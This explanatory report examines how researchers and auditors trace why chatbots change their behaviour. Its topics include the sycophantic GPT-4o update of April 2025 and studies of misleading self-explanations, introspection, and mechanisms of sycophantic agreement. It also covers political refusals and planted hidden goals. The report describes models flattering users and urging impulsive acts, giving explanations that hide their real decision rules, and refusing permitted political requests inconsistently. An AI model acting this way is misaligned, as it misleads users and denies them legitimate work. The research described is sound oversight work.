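An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. If a chatbot says it praised the coffee-cart plan because the user had quit their job for it, the explanation predicts less praise without that detail. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help with such predictions. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers expressed the benefit as

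gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, which means that the explanation removed 30 per cent of the errors.

The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. The average gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes and only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, which are closer to questions of stance. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A rule of sparing women would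 account for both choices, but no such rule appeared in the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model has and an outside observer lacks. The advantage was consistent but small: the other models' explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain, so most of the benefit did not require privileged access.

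Other research is divided on whether a model has any advantage in explaining its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned about itself and about the other from the same kind of data. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. By contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that as a model's behaviour drifted during training, its self-explanations followed the new behaviour, even though the training examples still described the old behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, calls the evidence for such privileged access mixed.

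A user can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it without settling this question. Karvonen and colleagues automated such tests. Their program finds an odd response, edits the prompt, collects up to 30 new responses and measures how often the oddity recurs. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" was the cause. When the program changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed comic. A full investigation costs one or two dollars. The coffee-cart owner could test the remark about quitting in a similar way by hand.

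Asking for a better explanation is less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes asking models which edits to a text would change their own decisions. Larger models more often chose edits that changed the decision, but prompting models with a rationale led to smaller, more human-looking edits that were less likely to do so. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models to explain themselves freely. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

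### Whether models can report their internal states

Explanations and predictions can both come from general knowledge of how chatbots behave. To test for introspection more directly, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed a model's internal state and asked the model about it. He recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations during a new conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

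To succeed, the model had to report an injection before naming the concept, so that it could not infer the concept from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings, and in 100 trials without an injection it never reported one. A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but if an injection is as likely as not, a denial lowers its probability only from 50 to 44 per cent. Lindsey warns that even when Opus identified the concept correctly, it may have invented the rest of its description, such as how the thought felt.

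Another of his experiments is closer to asking a chatbot why it said something. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the visible text, so it had real but limited access to a cause of what it said. But the injection also made the model claim an intention it had never had.

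The wording of a prompt also affects what a model reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeats a version of the test on an open model with 32 billion parameters. When the model was simply asked whether a concept had been injected, the probability that it would answer "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. Different prompting greatly improved detection, so a model's denial may not mean that it lacks the information.

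Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that the injections are unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. The two most capable models he tested did best, so newer ones may do better. But recognising an artificially strengthened concept is simpler than tracing praise to a reward in training, and success at the first doesn't show that a model can do the second.

### What users believe about the causes

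People also form their own theories of why a chatbot flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. They used 73 search terms to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, then grouped users' explanations by theme. Some users blamed training on human ratings, while others saw a business decision to keep people engaged. One thought the flattery was produced through the system prompt. Others blamed users, either for giving the chatbot cues to mirror or for collectively teaching it to flatter.

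These theories can overlap, because a company that wants more engagement could pursue it through training or a prompt. The number of people who hold each theory is uncertain. The researchers estimated that about 0.05 per cent of the discussion named training on human ratings as the main cause, but they counted keywords, which miss other ways of expressing the idea.

Users had better evidence that ChatGPT flattered them than of why it did. Some submitted deliberately bad business ideas and got approval. Others sent the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and received criticism. Users can learn from such comparisons that ChatGPT flatters more than another product, but not why, because the products differ in their training, prompts and much else. Comparisons from memory are even weaker evidence. One user recalled that ChatGPT was objective in April and became too agreeable after May, although its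 best-known period of flattery was in April.

The strongest evidence about a cause came from users who changed their own wording. When one user mentioned feeling unwell and asked whether bananas were an allergen, the chatbot's reply leaned towards an allergy. It gave a more balanced reply to a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. This supports the theory that users' cues matter, though the two questions also asked for different information. Training could also be a cause, since it may have made the model responsive to such cues.

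The user who blamed the system prompt cited a copy on GitHub that contained instructions for GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". If the copy was authentic, OpenAI gave the model an instruction that could plausibly encourage flattery. Showing that it did encourage flattery would have required running GPT-4o with and without that line. Even if that comparison had shown an effect, OpenAI could have written the line to make conversations feel natural rather than to keep people engaged.

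## Tracing a shift to training with the provider's records and the model's internals

Tracing a change in tone to training requires the old weights, the data and rewards used to train the new ones, and often the means to train the model again. Normally only the provider has these. OpenAI has described one such change, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in unusual detail. Its explanation is plausible, but it published much weaker evidence than its records could probably have supplied.

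### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

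Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), commenting on the company's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the prompt edit a temporary fix.

Some users blamed the prompt, including one on Reddit who later pointed to the line "match the user's vibe". Any improvement after Sunday's edit would be weak evidence for this, because a new instruction to avoid flattery can reduce flattery that training caused. Even if removing only the suspect line had helped, that would have shown only that the line added to the new model's flattery, and the old model might have been harmless with the same line.

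The timing suggests that the new weights caused the flattery, which became a problem when the new model arrived. OpenAI says that restoring the old model brought back more balanced responses, but the prompt had also changed by then, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. OpenAI could have made a better comparison during the rollback, when some users presumably still had the new weights and others already had the old ones, all with the edited prompt. Scoring a sample of both groups' conversations for flattery would have come close to isolating the effect of the weights. The company's account mentions no such comparison.

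OpenAI had also run an A/B test before the launch, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results. If it assigned those users at random, as companies usually do, this was a controlled experiment on the update as a whole. But OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model can do better on all of these.

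OpenAI's offline evaluations, the standard sets of questions it runs before a launch, had also generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, so the good results are almost no evidence against a cause in training. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

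### From one suspect to several

OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out in the week of the rollback and blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback. Willison found it "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, described several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

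An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering or a candid reply before reward-based training. The primary reward scores flattery 0.10 lower than candour, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.30 higher. Training multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. With β at 0.1, the formula given earlier for ideal reward-based training produces these rates of flattery.

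| Weight of primary reward | Weight of thumbs reward | Total advantage of flattery | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.10 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.02 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.07 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 48% |

When the company in this example moves from the first row to the second, flattery doubles, although the primary reward still scores every reply as before. Each of the last two rows reverses one of the two changes. Dropping the thumbs reward removes most of the rise, and restoring the primary reward's full weight removes a smaller part. "Training without the thumbs reward" is ambiguous, because the result is 33 per cent if the freed weight disappears and 27 per cent if it goes back to the primary reward. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

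OpenAI cautiously called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It reported no ablation, whereas xAI said that it had used ablations to find the harmful lines in Grok's prompt. OpenAI's account of the thumbs reward is still credible, because the company knew what it had changed, had seen user feedback favour agreeable replies, and had little to gain from blaming its own training. But the post does not establish how much of the flattery came from that reward, or whether any of the other changes contributed.

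The role of memory is especially unclear. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly. This seems consistent with the experiments in which memory profiles strongly affected some models and had no measurable effect on others.

### Checkpoints, retraining and influence

To establish a cause in training, a provider can start with its checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different times. Running the old and new checkpoints with the same prompt, memories and settings shows how much of a shift comes from the weights. This takes storage space and a few thousand replies, but no training. A series of checkpoints can also show when the flattery began. If the rate of flattery jumped just after a new reward was introduced, that reward becomes the leading candidate for the cause. However, if training applied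 all the new rewards from the start, every checkpoint contains the effects of all of them.

OpenAI may have had more useful evidence in the form of separate versions of GPT-4o, each trained with one adjustment. It says that it often tests many small adjustments to the training process independently and then combines them in a single model. If it kept the separate versions, it could have scored each one for flattery later. Three adjustments allow eight possible combinations, and OpenAI would have had five of them: the old model, the three versions with one adjustment each, and the finished update. It would have lacked the three versions with two adjustments each, which it would have needed most because it suspected that the harm came from the combination.

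Retraining is the most direct test. The company trains the model again without one reward or dataset, leaves everything else the same and measures how much flattery remains. Each omission requires another round of post-training, so leaving out ten changes one at a time takes ten rounds, and testing every combination takes 1,024. A company can save money by using a smaller model, but it may react differently to the same reward.

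Retraining also needs its own null test, because two training runs with the same data and rewards can produce different models if their random choices differ. Suppose the rate of flattery varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One run with the thumbs reward and one without it would then differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty, even if the reward had no effect. Averaging four runs of each kind would lower that threshold to about 7 points. Collecting more replies from the same two models would not lower it, because the variation is between models.

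Influence estimates avoid most of the retraining by calculating how much each training example pushed the model towards a behaviour. Let *f* be the model's score for a flattering reply minus its score for a candid one, and let *L(z)* be its error on training example *z*. A training step changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. To a first approximation, the step changes *f* by

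Δf ≈ −η × ∇f · ∇L(z),

where η is the size of the step, and the gradients ∇f and ∇L(z) list how steeply each quantity rises with each weight. In a toy model with two weights, let ∇f be (2, −1), ∇L(z) be (−3, 1) and η be 0.01. The product of the gradients is 2 × (−3) + (−1) × 1 = −7, so the example raises the advantage of flattery by 0.07. Adding up such terms over the whole of training gives an estimate of the example's influence.

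A real model has billions of weights and may learn from millions of examples, so the calculation requires heavy compression or sampling. The approximation treats each step as small and ignores how one example changes what the model learns from later ones. A company can check the estimates by retraining the model without the highest-ranked examples and, separately, without an equal number of random ones. If removing the highest-ranked examples reduces flattery no more than removing random ones, the ranking did no better than random selection.

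Rewards require a slightly different calculation, because the model learns from replies that it writes during training. In the simplest methods, each reply changes the weights in proportion to its total reward. Since the total is a weighted sum of separate rewards, the change can be split into one part for each. A provider that had logged the scores separately could therefore estimate how far the thumbs signal had moved the model towards flattery. But the estimate holds the replies fixed, whereas a model trained without the thumbs signal would have written different ones, and only retraining captures the effect of that difference.

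### Following an opinion through the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also run experiments that show how a cue changes a response inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* describes such an experiment on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

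They ran the model on both versions of a question. Then they repeated the run with the opinion, but replaced the activations of one layer, at the last position in the text, with those from the run without it. If the correct answer came back, the activations they had replaced must have been carrying the opinion's influence. They measured this as

recovery = (Δpatched − Δopinion) / (Δplain − Δopinion),

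where Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is 3/6, so replacing that layer's activations undid half of the opinion's effect.

As a control, the researchers swapped the labels of two options without stating any opinion, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, replacing activations had almost no effect in the control until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. With a stated opinion, the effect began at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the place where the model forms its answer before the model retrieved one.

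The researchers then looked for the components responsible and found that a small set of attention heads in the early layers carried the opinion. Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information from one position in the text to another. Switching off a few of these heads in Llama removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

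Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user disagreed only after a correct first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four did. Several of the influential heads in this case encoded the correct answer, which suggests that they were suppressing it.

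In both cases the model's outputs show it abandoning a correct answer under pressure, but the internal mechanisms seem to differ, so a repair aimed at one might not fix the other. It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial chatbots, which are probably far larger than these models. The researchers also chose factual questions on which the models gave in to the user, and nobody yet knows whether the same heads respond to a user's hopes for a business plan.

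### Agreement and praise inside a model

In the coffee-cart reply, the model praised the user and overlooked the missing wages. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether praise and false agreement come from one mechanism. They separated three behaviours: agreeing with a claim the model should know is false, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", the reply contains both false agreement and praise.

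For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's activations over responses that showed it and over responses that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction in activation space. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both in all layers.

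The researchers tested whether the model used these directions by adding them, one at a time, to its activations as it responded, a method called steering. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how much it praised the user. Steering towards praise increased praise, with little effect on how many false claims the model accepted. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models.

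If praise and agreement can be changed separately in commercial models too, a company that removes compliments after a complaint about sycophancy may leave the false agreement in place. The GPT-4o update combined flattery with encouragement of anger and impulsive acts. A training ablation scored only for praise could have missed that encouragement, which was more dangerous than the flattery.

These findings call for some caution because the researchers, not the model, wrote the praise in the responses. They also could not settle how false agreement relates to honesty in general. The direction that separates true from false agreement may partly reflect the model's knowledge of the facts, since the two differ in whether the claim is true.

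Character traits can be treated in the same way. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from those who studied prompt fingerprints and the GPT-4 of 2023, automated the method to monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale. These directions are called persona vectors. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Chen and colleagues also examined using them to control a model's character during fine-tuning. A provider could take a sycophancy reading at each checkpoint and see when the reading rose, perhaps before tests of the replies showed a problem. But a higher reading does not necessarily mean worse behaviour, as Kaplan found when harmless medical training shifted his models' power-seeking readings.

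None of this explains why training produced the heads or the directions. A model might have learned in pretraining to follow a stated opinion, because people in its texts often agree with each other, or in post-training, because agreement earned rewards. Researchers can investigate by switching off the same heads in the base model, which has had no post-training. If the base model is just as swayed by opinions and depends on the same heads, post-training probably did not create the mechanism, though it may have strengthened it. If the heads matter only in the finished model, post-training is the more likely source, but the comparison can't identify which reward or example was responsible.

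### Traces of training and planted behaviours

A model's internals sometimes reveal what it learned from. *Narrow Finetuning* compared 33 fine-tuned models with their versions before fine-tuning. It ran both versions on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens. It then translated these differences into the words the model associated with them, and also added the differences to the model's activations while the model wrote.

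The steered output could closely match the topic of the training data. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and buying high-growth stocks. A model trained on false facts about baking answered the same request with something like a cake recipe.

The researchers also tested whether AI agents could work out what a model had been trained to do without seeing the training data. Some agents could only chat with the two versions of the model, while others also received the words and steered texts. An AI grader that knew the right answer scored their reports from 1 to 5. Agents with this internal evidence did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training, and more than 30 times as well at identifying specific details. In an earlier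 auditing exercise of this kind, by Bricken and colleagues (2025), AI agents uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model.

Unlike in a real investigation, someone in these exercises knows the right answer and can score the auditors. But the planted behaviours came from narrow training, in which every example shared a theme. The researchers suspect that the clear traces are a form of overfitting, where a model learns its examples too specifically. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared. They warn that models like these may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat training.

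The GPT-4o update was broad in this sense because it combined several changes to data and rewards. The average difference between the old and new weights might have revealed little about a thumbs-up signal, which has no subject matter of its own. The method would be better suited to testing whether a company had trained its chatbot on, say, thousands of articles supporting one party. It also requires the weights from before and after training, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

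### A pattern of refusals without a known cause

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, faced this limit when it studied models' refusals of political requests. For its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), researchers asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. They sent the requests from Australia to servers mainly in the United States. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about places where the law permits such criticism and 34 per cent about places that restrict it.

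Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand or the leader of China. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the pamphlet when the leader was Trump. The Board therefore treats such explanations as unreliable.

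The models' opinions did not follow the same pattern as their refusals. When the researchers asked whether people should support or protest against a government, the models refused about as often for permissive governments as for restrictive ones. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, usually because of the danger to protesters. The high refusal rates are therefore poor evidence that the models approve of restrictive governments.

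The Board evaluated only outputs and says it cannot determine the cause. It lists biases in the training data, interactions between the methods companies use to shape behaviour, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Safety training seems a particularly plausible source, because a model trained to avoid putting people at risk might refuse to make a protest flyer for Bangkok more often than one for London, even if it hasn't absorbed any government's views. The places the Board compared also differ in much more than their speech laws, such as how violent their protests are and how much English-language criticism of their leaders exists.

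Outsiders could test part of the safety explanation by asking models for a flyer against the ruler of an invented country and mentioning in a random half of the requests that criticizing the ruler is a crime there. More refusals in that half would show that the models react to a stated legal risk. The test could not show whether a company intended this reaction or it emerged from general safety training.

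A separate study by American university researchers, published in *Nature* in May 2026, found that Chinese state-controlled media enter AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China, Fortune (2026) reports. In one example, ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

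The *Nature* study makes biased training data a more credible explanation for some political answers, but it does not explain the Board's result. It concentrated on differences between languages, while the Board asked all its questions in English. To attribute the 34 per cent to state media, researchers would need to do something like retrain one of the ten models without those texts and repeat the requests. The Board recommends that companies disclose government demands that affect their models' output. This would help to identify deliberate restrictions, but not effects of training data that the companies have not noticed.

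### What auditors may see

Little of the evidence described above is public. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, finds OpenAI unclear about even the broad methods it uses to acquire training data. Outside testers have had somewhat better access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, selected evaluation results and models with fewer safeguards. These were suitable for measuring dangerous capabilities but not for finding out which reward had changed a model's manner.

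In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Critics came to judge the companies by whether they gave these evaluators "employee-like access". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would be able to observe training and speak with staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says that commercial reasons sometimes prevent it from publishing information, including information about training, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

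News reports differ on whether METR is barred from seeing customer data and model architecture or only from publishing details about them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, states that both are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* states that Anthropic can redact customer data and certain details of the architecture from METR's reports. If the restriction applies only to publication, METR could trace a cue through the network and publish a general conclusion. If METR may not see the architecture at all, work on individual attention heads would be difficult. Without customer data, it also could not reconstruct why a particular user received a flattering reply.

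OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a general promise of access to resources such as "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi quotes the individual terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with what an investigation of a change in tone would require.

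| What the investigation needs | What OpenAI has agreed to provide |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Selected ones for Apollo Research; those of one large training run for METR |
| Training data | "Relevant" data for Apollo Research |
| Records of changes to training | Intervention records for Apollo Research |
| Tests used before release | Alignment evaluations and their results for Transluce |
| Model internals | Analysis by Goodfire, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
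| Retraining without one component | Computing power for "independent testing", with no mention of retraining |

Nearly all the necessary kinds of record exist, but they are divided among four organisations with other purposes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control. Whether training rewarded flattery is a question of the same form, and the same checkpoints and intervention records could help to answer it. Transluce's review of how well OpenAI's evaluations cover undesirable behaviour could reveal a gap like the one that allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o to be released. But none of the quoted terms mentions tone or political stance.

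Critics consider the access much narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees could matter a great deal in a case like GPT-4o's, where testers sensed a problem but the automated tests looked fine. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

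Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had asked in October for broader access to code and infrastructure, comparable to an employee's and including the training code. That would bring an auditor closer to running an ablation without relying on the company. OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

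These arrangements are voluntary, but the European Union has legal powers. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allow the European Commission to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can also evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, using an API or other technical means, including source code. The documentation required by the Act covers training methods, the origin of the data and what the model is designed to optimise for, so the Commission could learn from it that a provider had trained on users' ratings. But the Commission may use these powers only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, and a chatbot becoming more flattering would not automatically be grounds for either. Neither article mentions checkpoints or expressly requires a company to retrain a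 model to find out why it changed.
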